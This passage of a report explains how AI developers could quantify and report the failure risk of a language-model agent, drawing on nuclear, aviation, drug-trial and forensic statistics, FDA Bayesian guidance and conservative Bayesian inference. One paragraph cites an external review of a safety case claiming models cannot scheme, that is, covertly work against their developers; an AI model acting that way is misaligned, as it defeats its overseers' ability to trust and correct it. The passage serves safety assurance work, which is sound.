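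A flawed argument can also overstate the risk, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated probability is extremely low, almost any other value would be higher. For the same reason, doubt about the argument raises the lowest figure by the largest proportion. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent developer's whole analysis is wrong and that the failure rate is really 1 in 100. That adds about 1,000 expected failures a year, which raises the estimate from 97 to about 1,100. A reader who planned for the bound of about 10,000 would need to raise it by only 9%.

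If the reader can't rule out any failure rate, however high, the possible risk becomes much larger. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, calculate the worst case for someone who claims only that the failure probability is below *y*, with doubt *x*. The system then fails at rate *y* if the claim is right and always fails if it is wrong, so the overall risk is x + y − xy. For the agent, with 5% doubt, that is 5.1%. An expert who claims a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would need 99.91% confidence in that claim to be sure that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this is unforgiving, and think it unlikely that experts would express the even higher confidence needed for stricter targets.

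Their experiment with 12 safety experts suggests that the tail also matters with less extreme assumptions. The experts judged a protection system for a nuclear plant. Three thought it very unreliable. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, yet the mean failure rate implied by their judgments was about 1 in 100.

AI developers do not always report this kind of doubt. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models are incapable of scheming, or covertly working against their developers. The reviewers found no analysis of how much confidence each claim needed. They recommend that reviewers ask the developer how confident it is in the main claim, or at least which parts it considers weakest, ideally after forming their own view of the weak points. Methods for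 calculating such confidence are still being developed. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents one for structured safety arguments.

### Backup claims

In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) imagines a set of new airliner models. Ninety percent have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have a probability of 1 in 100. A passenger who boards a newly certified model without knowing which kind it is accepts a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Proving an even lower accident rate for the good models would hardly change this, because almost all the risk comes from the bad ones. A developer can reduce this kind of risk by adding a second, more modest claim that would hold even if its main safety claim were wrong.

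According to Strigini, safety analyses often contain material that could limit the damage if the main claim is wrong. For example, an engineer might be able to say that even if the main claim of 1 in 10 million is wrong, other facts about the design support a limit of 1 in 10,000. This material would be superfluous if everyone were certain of the main claim, but regulators like to see it, and Strigini argues that they are right.

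Suppose the agent has a separate permission check that blocks irreversible actions unless the user confirms them. The developer argues that even if its simulated sessions are a poor guide to real use, this check keeps the failure rate below 1 in 100. For the reader with 5% doubt about the main claim, this backup claim lowers the maximum risk from 0.6% to 0.145%. If the developer instead ran 27,000 more clean sessions, for a total of 30,000, and claimed a bound of 1 in 10,000, the reader's maximum risk would fall only to 0.51%.

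The developer also has to support the backup claim. If the reader is only 90% sure that the permission check works, and still allows for a rate of 1 in 10 otherwise, the maximum risk is 0.19%. The evidence for the check should come from outside the 3,000 sessions. If the same simulated users tested both the agent and the check, one mistake in their design could undermine both claims.

Backup claims matter most just after release and add little after enough safe operation. An agent that failed in 1 session out of 10 would get through 50 live sessions without failing only about once in 200 attempts, so a short period of careful monitoring would nearly rule out that failure rate. An agent that failed once in 100 sessions would have a 61% chance of passing the same check, so ruling out that rate would take longer. Bishop and colleagues calculate that someone who starts with 80% confidence in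 a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 needs 1,000 accident-free missions to believe the risk is below about 1 in 10,000.

An agent that runs 10 million sessions a year completes 50 sessions in less than three minutes. But at that scale, an agent that failed in 1 session out of 10 would take about 2,700 unsafe actions a day, and monitoring only helps if someone notices them. The developer should therefore start with a small number of users and check their sessions closely.

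### Combining and comparing risks

Bounds become misleading when a regulator adds them together. Suppose the developer tests ten kinds of unsafe action separately, each in its own 3,000 sessions, and sees no failures. Each bound is about 0.1%, and their sum is about 1%. The true total would be that high only if all ten rates were near their limits. With a separate uniform prior for each rate, the 95% credible bound on the total is about 0.52% and the mean is 0.33%.

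Multiplying cautious figures exaggerates the result even faster, as in the earlier example of damage from cyber attacks. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser criticise US agencies for making a cautious assumption at each step of a cancer risk assessment.

They also show that overestimating some risks more than others can reverse their ranking. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but an agency overestimates A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator might ban B even though it is safer.

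The same can happen with agents. The rival developer's bound was five times higher only because it ran 600 sessions instead of 3,000. Switching to posterior means does not solve this problem if the regulator uses a uniform prior, because the means are about 1 in 600 for the rival and 1 in 3,000 for the main example. If the regulator has good reason to use Beta(1, 99,999) for both, the means are 1 in 100,600 and 1 in 103,000, so the regulator can see that the tests barely distinguish the two agents.

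A high bound can even make someone less cautious. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first baby to test positive in a genetic screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was below 2% using the upper bound for the test's false-positive rate, but about 5% using the posterior mean, based on a prior that drew on medical experts. The upper bound overstated the error rate, which made the danger look smaller. Similarly, a developer who used an upper bound for the false-alarm rate of a monitor that had never raised a false alarm could be too quick to dismiss its first warning.

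The best argument for the mean is that it uses everything the developer knows and that means can be added. *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide for judging changes to nuclear plants, uses means for the initial comparison with the NRC's risk guidelines and describes adding them across independent hazards as "mathematically correct". The NRC treats doubts about the models, and about risks they leave out, separately from the mean. Plant operators must show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change the assessment.

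A regulator can use means and still be just as careful. Nichols and Zeckhauser compare a chemical that causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people a year with another that has a 5% chance of causing it in 1 in 1,000 and a 95% chance of being harmless. The second is worse in the worst case, but a person exposed to it has half the chance of getting cancer. A regulator that particularly fears one kind of harm can give that harm more weight in the decision rule. If it also replaces the mean with an upper bound, it counts the same caution twice.

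### When the prior does most of the work

With the Beta(1, 99,999) prior, the developer expected 100 unsafe actions a year before the test and 97 after it. The prior carries as much weight as 100,000 trials, and the test adds only 3,000. A regulator that sees "97 a year, based on 3,000 clean sessions" could easily think the figure came from the test, when it came almost entirely from the prior.

A prior this strong could remain wrong even after a failure. One failure in the 3,000 sessions would have raised the mean only to about 194 a year. The prior gave a 3% chance of seeing any failure in the test, so a developer that saw one should also reconsider whether its earlier agent was comparable.

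Some methods don't rely on one complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, described in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), considers every prior that fits what the assessor is willing to state and reports the least favourable result. But the least favourable prior for a mean can differ from the one for a bound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that using one in place of the other gives overly optimistic figures.

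The strongest argument for a confidence bound is that it needs no prior, so an optimistic developer and a sceptical auditor who agree on the test data will calculate the same number. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) extends this advantage to kinds of failure that nobody has yet seen, by putting an upper limit on the probability that the next input will cause one. The developer can stop testing once the limit falls below a chosen threshold. The guarantee holds for any distribution of inputs, provided the test inputs are independent draws from it.

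Bounds can also make sense for a regulator whose main concern is preventing harm. A report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, states that mean estimates would minimise the social cost of errors in estimating risk, while upper bounds lead to too much spending on risk control but also to lower health risks. Finkel's *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative* similarly cautions the US Environmental Protection Agency against abandoning prudent estimates too quickly.

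This argument is most persuasive when the regulator has no good way to check the developer's prior. Requiring a bound of 1 in 1,000 lets through at most 5% of the agents that fail more often than that, however confident their developers are. Some acceptable agents will also fail the test, and their developers will have to accept a delay.

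## Submitting a Bayesian estimate to a regulator

A developer that submits a posterior probability is also asking the regulator to accept a prior. Drug companies do the same when they use earlier trials to support a new one. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives them nonbinding recommendations on how to choose a prior, set a standard for success and document both.

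The guidance was still a draft when Clinical Leader, a trade newsletter, covered it on 5 June 2026 in *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), so a developer should check for a final version before citing it. The comment period ended on 13 March. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2026) praised the draft. RAPS (2026), a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the drug industry's trade group PhRMA and others supported it but wanted clarifications and more examples. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, asked when the FDA would want to inspect a sponsor's software or raw data, because some sponsors have legal or commercial reasons for not sharing them.

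In Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), the statistician Sander Greenland objects that "weakly informative" has no standard definition. He has reviewed studies that used the label for priors that pushed the results heavily towards one outcome. A regulator therefore needs to know how strongly a prior influences the result, whatever the sponsor calls it.

### Three ways to set the standard

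Before a trial, the sponsor states what result will count as success. In a Bayesian trial the criterion usually has the form

Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the size of the treatment effect in the population, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the lowest acceptable probability that the drug achieves it. If lower values are better, the criterion becomes Pr(d < a) > c. The agent developer could use this version, with the agent's failure rate as d and 1 in 1,000 as a. With a uniform prior, 3,000 sessions without a failure give a 95.03% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The agent would pass if c were 95% and fail if c were 97.5%.

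The FDA describes three ways to choose a and c. One is to calibrate them to the error rate of a conventional trial, in which an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of succeeding. The sponsor sets a to zero, or to an agreed margin if it only needs to show that the drug is not much worse than another. It then adjusts c, by algebra or by simulating many trials, until the error rate is low enough. The FDA considers this suitable when a sponsor uses Bayesian methods to run a complex adaptive trial, which changes as results come in, rather than to combine several sources of information. Calibration may also suit priors that express a lack of relevant information.

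An agent that fails once in 1,000 sessions has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 sessions without a failure, so the developer would need 3,688 failure-free sessions to meet the 2.5% standard. This requirement gives the regulator the same protection as a 97.5% confidence bound, although the developer reports the result as a posterior probability.

A sponsor can also interpret the posterior directly. If the probability that a drug works is 98%, the sponsor and the FDA can discuss whether a 2% probability that it doesn't is low enough for that disease. This interpretation can be appropriate when the analysis draws on outside data, but only if the prior accurately and comprehensively reflects those data. With the two-grade prior from its deployment decision, the agent developer would report a 98.3% probability that its agent is acceptable.

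The remaining approach sets the thresholds by considering the consequences. In its simplest form, the sponsor chooses a value of a large enough that the benefit outweighs the drug's known risks. The sponsor could also consider how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist, or choose the criterion that minimises expected loss, counting both the harm of approving an ineffective drug and that of rejecting an effective one. The agent's deployment rule follows the same reasoning, and requires c to be L/(1 + L) for a loss ratio of L. As before, the agent passes at a ratio of 50 but not at 100. The FDA gives less detail about when to use this approach than about the other two, and does not specify whose losses a sponsor should count.

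### Borrowing from earlier trials

The FDA approved REBYOTA in 2022 after a trial that used a Bayesian prior. The product transplants gut microbes to prevent repeat infections with the bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. Its main trial was a randomised, double-blind comparison with a placebo. The primary analysis combined the results with those of an earlier-phase, placebo-controlled trial of the same product.

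This was a favourable case for borrowing, because both trials tested the same product against a placebo for the same purpose. Borrowing from adults to support a children's trial is harder to justify. When sponsors did this for two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, FDA reviewers had to decide whether the disease was similar enough in children and adults. They concluded that the adult data were relevant because the underlying biology is similar, although the disease progresses differently in children.

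Even relevant data can be too influential. The FDA warns that if a sponsor gave adult results full weight, those results would often meet the success criterion by themselves, whatever the children's results were.

The agent developer's Beta(1, 99,999) prior has this problem. Before any testing, it makes a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 practically certain. If 80 of the 3,000 test sessions failed, the observed rate would be 27 times the limit, but the posterior probability that the true rate is below the limit would still be about 99%. A regulator should not accept a test that an agent can pass with that many failures.

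### What the sponsor has to document

The FDA asks for the prior, the success criterion and the analysis plan before the trial starts, early enough for its staff to respond. The sponsor adds the results after the trial. The table applies the main items to the agent, assuming the developer used the Beta(1, 99,999) prior.

| What the FDA asks for | What the agent developer would submit |
|---|---|
| A prior fixed in advance, with its assumptions | Beta(1, 99,999), fixed before the first session |
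| Sources used and excluded, with reasons | Logs of 100,000 sessions with one earlier agent, and the reasons for leaving out the two earlier agents that were unsafe |
| The influence of the prior | Worth 100,000 trials against 3,000 observed, or 97% of the total |
| Success criterion and operating characteristics | Success if the probability of a rate below 1 in 1,000 exceeds 95%; an agent that fails once in 100 sessions would nearly always pass |
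| Results under other reasonable priors | A mean of 97 unsafe actions a year, but 1,150 with the two-grade prior and 3,331 with the uniform prior |
| Conflict between prior and data | None visible, since the prior gave a clean run a 97% chance |
| Code | Scripts for the main and alternative analyses, with software versions |

The row on sources may be the most informative, because a prior based on one very safe predecessor can look reasonable to a regulator who doesn't know that two of the ten comparable agents were unsafe. The FDA asks sponsors to evaluate all the relevant evidence, including evidence that gives reason for scepticism, and to explain how they avoided picking favourable studies. It also notes that sponsors can sometimes benefit from deciding how much to borrow from other results before seeing them.

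The 97% is the prior effective sample size, 100,000, divided by the 103,000 trials in the prior and test combined. The FDA suggests this kind of ratio as a measure of the prior's influence but does not set a maximum. If the developer reduced the ratio to 50%, the prior would count as much as the 3,000 test sessions.

One way to do this is with a power prior, which counts each earlier trial as a fraction of a new one. A discounting factor of 0.03 would make the 100,000 earlier sessions count as 3,000. The developer could apply this factor in two ways. If they scale the counts, the prior is equivalent to 0.03 failures in 3,000 sessions, and the mean after the clean test is about 50 unsafe actions a year. If they raise the prior's probability density to the power of 0.03, the mean is about 1,670 a year.

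Both discounted priors have the weight of about 3,000 trials, but their results differ by a factor of 33. Scaling the counts keeps the prior mean at 1 in 100,000. Because the discounted prior has less weight, the clean test halves that mean, which puts the estimate below the original 97. Raising the density to a power instead increases the prior mean to about 1 in 3,000. An auditor therefore needs both the prior mean and the effective sample size, which the FDA lists as measures of influence.

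A sponsor can also use a mixture prior, which gives the earlier evidence less weight if the new results contradict it. Suppose the agent developer gives 50% weight to Beta(1, 99,999) and 50% to the uniform prior. If three sessions failed, the weight on the earlier agent's record would drop to about 7%, and the mean would be about 12,500 unsafe actions a year, compared with 388 under the original prior.

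After a clean test, however, the mixture hardly helps. The optimistic prior gives a clean run a high probability, so its weight rises from 50% to almost 100%, and the mean is 98 a year instead of 97. Most safety tests developers submit will have few or no failures, so a regulator cannot rely on a conflict between prior and data to expose an optimistic prior.

Operating characteristics are more useful for this. The FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which the sponsor will use on the real data, from design priors, which it uses to simulate how the trial might turn out. Some design priors should be pessimistic. If the agent developer simulated agents from its two-grade prior, 20% of them would be unsafe. If it then used Beta(1, 99,999) as the analysis prior, nearly all of them would pass, so 20% of the passing agents would still be unsafe. If passing instead required no failures in 3,000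 sessions, 1.7% of the passing agents would be unsafe.

The FDA advises against using the conventional error rate to measure how much a sponsor has borrowed from other data. That rate is calculated on the assumption that the drug has no effect, while the borrowed data suggest that it has one. The advice is fair if the borrowed data are relevant. For an AI agent, their relevance is usually the point in dispute, so it seems wise for the developer to report how often an unsafe agent would pass, even if it did not calibrate its criterion to that rate.

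### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor often has some evidence about a system before testing, but not enough to justify a full prior. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the part that the assessor can defend. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, apply it to safety software for nuclear plants and autonomous vehicles. The assessor proceeds as follows:

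1. State a limited belief, such as "we are 75% confident that the failure rate is no higher than the engineering goal". Call the goal ε and the confidence θ.
2. State the bound b that the system has to meet, which is less strict than the goal.
3. Run the test, and consider every prior that is consistent with the stated belief.
4. Find the prior that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the bound, and report that confidence.

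After n clean, independent trials, the least favourable prior is simple. It puts all of θ exactly at the goal, the worst rate that the stated belief allows. It puts the rest just above the bound, where an unacceptable system is most likely to pass. The lowest possible confidence in the bound is then

θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − b)<sup>n</sup>]

In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor examines a safety system that acts only when something demands it. The assessor is 75% confident that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and needs to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the formula gives

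0.75 × 0.905 / (0.75 × 0.905 + 0.25 × 0.368) = 0.88

The assessor can therefore claim at least 88% confidence in the bound. Reaching 95% takes about 20,500 clean demands, and 99% takes about 38,900. A standard 95% confidence bound would need 29,956, but it is a different kind of claim because it doesn't use the assessor's initial 75%.

The agent developer's two-grade prior puts 80% on a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 20% on 1 in 1,000. This method would put the probability at the same two rates, so the prior is the least favourable one for the developer's test. The developer therefore needs to justify only being 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, without claiming that agents come in only two grades. If it can, 3,000 clean sessions support at least 98.3% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

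The least favourable prior depends on the claim. The mean number of unsafe actions is highest when the remaining 20% of the prior probability is placed on a failure rate of about 1 in 2,200 sessions. An agent with that rate is more likely to pass the test than one that fails once in 1,000 sessions, but it still fails often enough to raise the mean. This prior is consistent with the developer's belief and gives a mean of about 1,280 unsafe actions a year, compared with 1,150 under the two-grade prior. A developer that reports both a bound and a mean should find the least favourable prior for each separately.

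Assessors who can justify additional beliefs can include them as constraints. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* shows that as the constraints become more detailed, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis with a full prior. The reported figure therefore improves only as the assessor supplies more evidence about the system.

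### When clean tests lower confidence

The calculations so far assume independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows the assessor to doubt that assumption. Its example is a nuclear protection system that must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, a target used for part of the protection system at Sizewell B in the UK.

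Salako and Zhao compare three assessors with different priors. All three expect an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but their initial confidence that the system meets the target is 60%, 63% and 83%. Each also assigns a 5% probability to positively correlated results, in which successes and failures cluster, and 5% to negatively correlated ones, in which they tend to alternate. As failure-free tests accumulate, each assessor's conservative confidence rises almost as fast as it would with independent tests, then peaks and falls towards zero.

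The same thing happens to the agent. The table shows the lowest confidence someone could have that its failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, if they start out 80% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The last column adds a 5% probability that the sessions are positively correlated.

| Clean sessions | Sessions certainly independent | 5% doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
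| 1,000 | 91% | 87% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 91% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | 44% |

Confidence falls because a very long clean run starts to suggest that the test results are correlated. An agent that fails independently once in 10,000 sessions has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. If the results are perfectly correlated, though, an agent that passes the first session passes all the others too, so an unsafe agent would have a 99.9% chance of a clean run of any length. Salako and Zhao mention that this could happen in practice if the test cases are unrepresentatively easy or the scoring misses failures.

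The fall to 44% is a worst case, and it depends on the assumption that even a good agent fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the assessor believes that the software might have no faults at all, that possibility can explain a long run without failures. In another of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor is 70% confident that a simple nuclear protection system is free of faults. With a 5% doubt about independence, that assessor's confidence would level off at about 93% instead of falling. This is little help to AI developers, because Salako and Zhao say that software for autonomous vehicles cannot be expected to be fault-free when it relies on imperfect machine learning, and the same surely applies to a language-model agent.

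A few failures during testing can eventually increase confidence. In an example about autonomous vehicles, Salako and Zhao find that confidence eventually declines if testing produces no failures, but can eventually approach 100% if it produces some. Isolated failures are evidence against perfect correlation, and they show that the test can detect a failure. However, each one greatly increases the amount of failure-free testing needed afterwards.

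A developer can check the explanations directly, and should not respond by stopping its tests early. For example, it could plant known unsafe actions in the session logs to see whether the scoring finds them, or run the same simulated users against an agent known to be unsafe. For the agent being tested, these checks would be more useful than thousands of additional sessions, because 3,000 sessions are already close to the 91% peak at about 3,300.

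### Leaving the prior to the regulator

A developer could avoid the argument about its prior by reporting only the likelihood ratio. Forensic scientists do this with evidence such as DNA. They report how much more probable their findings are if the suspect left the sample than if someone else did, and the court combines this with the rest of the evidence.

If the acceptable failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the agent developer would report that its clean run was about 15 times as probable with an acceptable agent as with an unsafe one. The regulator could then apply its own prior, as in the earlier example of 1,000 submitted agents, without knowing the developer's prior.

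In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), NIST statisticians Steven Lund and Hari Iyer objected to the forensic practice. They argue that Bayesian decision theory applies to a person who updates their own beliefs with their own likelihood ratio. In their view, it does not justify using an expert's ratio in someone else's calculation, because the ratio depends partly on personal choices, such as which statistical model to use. They want experts to show how the ratio changes under different reasonable assumptions.

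Gittelson and colleagues replied in 2018 that nobody advocates accepting an expert's ratio without question, and that courts already examine the basis for such ratios. They maintain that the ratio is the most informative summary of the evidence, if the expert explains how they produced it. Other forensic statisticians oppose putting an interval around the ratio, arguing that it already accounts for the expert's uncertainty and that an interval would count that uncertainty twice.

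The two sides agree that the decision-maker should see the assumptions, which matter a lot for AI tests. The ratio of 15 becomes 20 if "acceptable" means 1 failure in a million, and about 4 if the sessions are correlated enough to be worth only 1,580 independent ones. It becomes about 400 if unsafe agents have failure rates spread evenly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, because most of them would then have failed the test. That spread is itself a prior, so a ratio is free of priors only if it compares one stated failure rate with another.

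Lund and Iyer's objection is therefore a good reason not to send the ratio alone, but it doesn't make the ratio useless. The developer can report it for a few pairs of failure rates, along with the number of sessions, the number of failures and the evidence for independence. A regulator that prefers other rates can then calculate its own ratio. If there were no failures, it only has to divide (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> for the acceptable rate by the same expression for the unsafe one.

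### What carries over to AI systems

AI developers could adopt nearly all of the FDA's documentation requirements, and may find some easier to meet than drug companies do. The FDA prefers records of individual patients to published summaries, because reviewers can use the records to check whether the earlier data are relevant. A developer usually has logs of individual sessions with its earlier agents, and could let an auditor compare them with logs from the new agents.

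The prior is much harder to carry over. The FDA judges whether earlier data are relevant by considering how similar the patients, treatment and measurements were, how recent the data are, and what has changed since. REBYOTA was the same product in both trials, but a new AI agent may have a different underlying model, new tools and different users from its predecessor, and its developer may have changed the definition of an unsafe action. Reviewers of the diabetes drugs could also draw on what doctors know about the disease in adults and children, but AI developers have no comparably established science for predicting which behaviours a new model will share with an old one.

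Failure rates are also weak evidence to borrow. The FDA notes that borrowing from randomised comparisons usually requires fewer assumptions than borrowing from a single group. The earlier agent's 1 failure in 100,000 sessions is a single-group result, and it could be due to easy sessions as much as to a safe agent. The developer could rerun the old agent on the same tasks as the new one. Because failures are so rare, this comparison would detect only large changes, but it would show whether the new tasks are much harder than the old ones.

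Drug companies propose informative priors mostly for trials in rare diseases and in children, where they cannot find enough patients. AI developers can often run more sessions instead. A developer that can afford 3,000 more sessions is better off running them than arguing about the relevance of 100,000 old ones. The case for borrowing from old data is strongest for expensive tests, such as campaigns by human experts, but developers have run fewer of those and so have less data to borrow.

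A developer with a limited track record can still use conservative Bayesian inference by starting from a modest belief. The agent developer's 80% came from eight acceptable agents out of ten, which is compatible with a long-run share as low as 44%. Starting from 44%, the 3,000 clean sessions support at least 92% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, if the sessions were independent. That is well below 98.3%, but the developer could defend it without claiming its new agent is nearly identical to an old one.

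## How readers' beliefs and developers' interests affect what should be reported

A safety report usually has several readers, who may not share the developer's prior or its view of how bad the possible outcomes would be. Some may also suspect that a developer that profits from approval has tested and reported in the most flattering way. Economists who study readers with different beliefs recommend reporting detailed evidence and letting each reader decide. Those who study self-interested companies recommend tying the standard of proof to what the company stands to gain.

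### Reports for readers who disagree

*A Model of Scientific Communication* (Andrews and Shapiro, 2022) describes an analyst who sees data X that depend on an unknown quantity θ. A reporting rule c turns the data into a report, c(X). Each reader *a* has a prior for θ and suffers a loss L(d, θ) from making decision *d*.

Decision risk is the loss a reader expects if the report is itself the decision and everyone has to follow it:

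R<sub>a</sub>(c) = E<sub>a</sub>[L(c(X), θ)]

Communication risk is the loss the reader expects if they can read the report, update their beliefs and then make their own best decision:

R<sub>a</sub><sup>∗</sup>(c) = E<sub>a</sub>[min<sub>d</sub> E<sub>a</sub>[L(d, θ) | c(X)]]

E<sub>a</sub> is an average under reader *a*'s prior. If all readers had the same prior and the same losses, the analyst could report the best decision for them, and the two risks would be equal. When readers differ, a rule that is good for making decisions can inform them poorly.

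Andrews and Shapiro's main example is a trial of a deworming drug. Scientists compare the weight gain of treated and untreated children, and governments use the result to set a subsidy. Everyone accepts that the drug cannot reduce growth, but in a small trial the treated children may gain less by chance. This happened in a 1996 trial by Kruger and colleagues, in which 15 treated children gained 0.9 kg on average and 14 untreated children gained 1.0 kg.

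If governments had to adopt the reported number, the scientists should report zero instead of −0.1 kg. The true effect is zero or more, so zero is always closer to it. If the true effect were 0.2 kg, the squared error would fall from 0.09 to 0.04. Replacing negative results with zero therefore lowers decision risk for every reader.

But replacing a negative result with zero raises communication risk. A result of −2 kg is stronger evidence of a small effect than −0.1 kg, but the report would show both as zero. Suppose a government's prior is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 kg for the full curve, and the trial has a standard error of 1 kg. Its best estimate of the effect would be 0.55 kg after a result of −0.1 kg, but 0.32 kg after −2 kg. The government gains nothing from the replacement, because it can rule out a negative subsidy itself. Kruger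 and colleagues published the two averages unaltered.

An AI developer could face the same choice. Suppose it adds a filter, and the agent fails four times in 3,000 sessions with the filter and twice without it. Because the filter can only block actions, "no change" would be closer to the truth than "twice as many failures". Readers still need both counts, because a larger gap, such as 20 failures against two, would suggest a problem with the test.

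Andrews and Shapiro prove that merging different results into one report never helps readers who decide for themselves. They also show that no report is better than one that keeps all the data's information about θ. For independent sessions with a constant failure rate, the number of sessions and the number of failures contain all of that information.

A "pass" or "fail" verdict discards the number of failures. Suppose a business wants to use the agent for low-stakes work. Using an unsafe agent would cost it $500,000, and doing without an acceptable one would cost $100,000, a loss ratio of only 5. The business shares the developer's two-grade prior, which gives the agent a 20% chance of being unsafe. It should therefore use the agent even after one failure in 3,000 sessions. But if the developer reports only whether there were any failures, the business cannot tell one failure from ten and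 has to reject the agent after either. Its communication risk is about $25,700 with the verdict and $22,900 with the count.

The conflict is greater when a trial compares several treatments and they do equally well. An analyst choosing for everyone should pick one at random, because any treatment is better than none, while an analyst informing doctors should report the tie so that each doctor can use other knowledge about the patient. Andrews and Shapiro prove that, in this example, every rule that is sensible by one standard is wasteful by the other. They point out that UpToDate, a publisher of medical guidance, reports ties. It tells doctors that no antidepressant is clearly more effective than the others and suggests choosing on other grounds, such as the patient's preference.

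Readers may also disagree about how far to trust some evidence, such as the logs of the developer's earlier agent. If the developer had to produce one estimate for everyone to adopt, it should give the logs less weight the more its readers disagree about their bias. If readers can correct for the bias themselves, the developer doesn't need to reduce the logs' weight because of this disagreement, as long as it states what that weight is. It could do this by reporting the old and new sessions separately. In either case, the developer should give less weight to evidence whose bias every reader is unsure about.

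If an analyst only wants to limit the highest expected loss of any reader, and the audience includes every blend of its members' beliefs, then a rule that is best for decisions is also best for communication. A recommendation alone can then protect the reader with the highest expected loss as well as the full data would, though other readers could still benefit from the counts.

Andrews and Shapiro think the decision standard fits a body that chooses for everyone, such as a government committee deciding which treatment to reimburse. A regulator makes this kind of choice when it decides on approval. But the developer's report only informs that choice, so the communication standard seems right for the report.

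### When an estimate and a standard error are enough

A developer could also report a full posterior distribution, which readers with other priors can convert into their own. In Andrews and Shapiro (2026), *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors*, the analyst reports the posterior from a central prior. Readers multiply it by the ratio of their own prior to the central one, then rescale it so that the probabilities sum to 1. For example, the agent developer could report the posterior from a uniform prior. A regulator with the Beta(1, 99,999) prior could convert it and get the same estimate, 97 unsafe actions a year, that it would get by analysing the sessions itself.

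Researchers more often report an estimate and a standard error, which readers tend to treat as a normal distribution. Andrews and Shapiro measure the possible harm to a reader's decision by regret, the extra loss the reader should expect from acting on this approximation instead of the true posterior. If readers' losses and priors do not vary too wildly, the worst regret lies between two fixed multiples of a distance between the two distributions. To find this distance, the analyst plots the cumulative probabilities of both and adds together the largest gap in each direction. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones.

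They suggest the following check:

1. Calculate the estimate and its standard error.
2. Approximate the posterior by bootstrapping (resampling or reweighting) the data.
3. Compare the two distributions.
4. Report the estimate and standard error if the distributions are close, and the whole bootstrap distribution if they are not.

They applied this to articles in the 2021 *American Economic Review* that used a bootstrap and whose results they could obtain. The usual report was accurate for some quantities and not for others, sometimes within the same article.

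The check can give false reassurance when a safety test finds no failures. Every resample of 3,000 clean sessions is also clean, so the bootstrap puts the failure rate at exactly zero. The usual report also gives zero, with the zero standard error described earlier, so the two match perfectly even though both are far too certain. Each is at distance 1, the largest possible, from the posterior based on a uniform prior.

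Reporting that posterior's mean and standard deviation would be better but still poor. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts 16% of its probability on failure rates below zero, and its distance from the posterior is about 0.29. A developer with few or no failures should therefore use an explicit prior, which the method also allows. It should then report the whole posterior, which takes only two numbers for a beta distribution.

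### A developer with a stake in approval

Andrews and Shapiro's analyst wants every reader to decide well and, in their 2022 model, commits to a reporting rule before seeing the data. A developer that profits from approval may not share that goal or commit to a rule in advance. Principal-agent hypothesis testing studies this problem. The principal is a regulator that does not know how good a product is, and the agent (not an AI agent) is the company that wants to sell it.

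*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a $10 million drug trial that leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs will be ineffective. Lowering the approval rate for ineffective drugs to 0.5% would turn the expected $40 million gain into an expected $5 million loss, which would deter companies from testing drugs they know are ineffective.

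The same rule applies to AI. A developer that knows its system is unsafe still gains by testing it if

error rate × reward > cost of the test

If approval is worth $1 billion and the test costs $1 million, a 5% error rate gives this developer an expected profit of $49 million. That rate, though conventional in science, would therefore give developers in this position an incentive to submit systems they know to be unsafe. At 0.1%, the expected profit is zero, but the agent in the running example would need 6,905 clean sessions to pass, compared with 2,995 at 5%.

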